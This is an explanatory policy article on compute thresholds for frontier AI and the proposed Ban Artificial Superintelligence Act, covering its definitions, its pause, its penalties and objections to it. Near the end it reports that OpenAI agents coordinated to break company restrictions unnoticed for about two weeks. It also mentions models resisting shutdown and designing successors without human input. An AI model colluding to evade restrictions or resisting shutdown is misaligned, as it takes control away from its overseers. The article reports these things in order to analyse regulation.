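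机器之心 reports a stronger claim by Kaplan, that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even without limiting its own research. It would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If Kaplan is right, a threshold for individual models might never apply to such a developer, but a cap on its total compute for capabilities work would still slow it down.

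Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden other companies.

The lower threshold would also become outdated quickly. At the rates of improvement Barnett cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁵ FLOP seven months to two years from now.

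backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since it suggests that smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it.

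At the speed MIRI assumes, 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly four months on 10,000 H100 chips, which is enough chips for satellites to find the site, but 10²⁵ FLOP would take the same time on only 1,000. So inspectors could probably still detect a secret attempt to train a model like Fable 5 from scratch, but not for long if training methods keep improving.

### A ban that covers what a model could become

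The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act instead classifies systems by what they can do or could easily be made to do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

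Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Act would ban developing or deploying either kind.

Because of the words "easily be modified", the ban takes account of training that has not happened yet. If a model fell short of human performance in several fields but a month of RL would make up the difference, its developer could not defend it by pointing out that the RL had never taken place. The compute rules in California and Europe would count the extra training only once it began.

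A regulator would find it hard to decide which modifications count as easy, because the summary gives no limit on compute, cost or time. The compute for the Kimi team's coding run would cost less than about $1,000 at MIRI's rate, but the team also needed 1,700 tasks written by experts, so the regulator would have to decide whether to count the expertise as well as the computation. Testing is also difficult, because the surest way to find out whether a modification would produce a banned system is to make the modification.

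Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Whether this pause covers fine-tuning depends on what counts as "advanced AI development". Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release mentions fine-tuning, RL or a compute threshold.

The sponsors' stated purpose suggests that the pause should cover at least some later training. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders calls for a pause on "the development of increasingly powerful AI" and objects to companies making their products "even more advanced". Six months of RL on a frontier model would make it more advanced in this sense, but a hospital's fine-tuning of a small model would not, and Cappelletti describes the pause as applying to the most advanced systems.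 A pause limited to new pretraining would have allowed OpenAI to go from GPT-4o to o1, which seems contrary to the sponsors' aim.

The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle", which should include post-training even if the pause does not cover it. It would also supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown. Removing them may require fine-tuning or RL, so a pause on all later training would need an exception for this work.

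### Objections to its breadth and the sponsors' case

Reason magazine objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize today's AI, and the bill's definition partly supports this objection. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, which is close to the bill's wording. If Brockman was right, the ban could cover a model that people already use, and the agency would have to supervise its destruction.

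In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes the target more narrowly, as AI so powerful that humans can no longer control it or turn it off. The summary's definition would also ban a model that matched human performance at a wide range of tasks but still shut down when told to.

A broad definition matters more in this Act than in SB 53 because the penalties are heavier. A person who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A developer would need a much clearer definition to decide whether another round of RL was legal than to decide whether to publish a report under SB 53. Lawmakers could provide one by setting a compute limit for modifications and listing the tests that a model must not pass afterwards.

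The sponsors argue that companies have already lost control of their systems. In their press release, they cite the OpenAI agents that coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They also quote earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous, and argue that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep them. Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

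These incidents are a good reason to regulate post-training, since the agents were finished models, not base models. They do not settle how broad the definition should be. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress. California's recommendations include a power to cap such self-improvement, and the state describes the danger as a model that designs its own successor without human input. A rule that covered only that case would let a laboratory keep training an old model on code, medicine and science as long as people directed the work.
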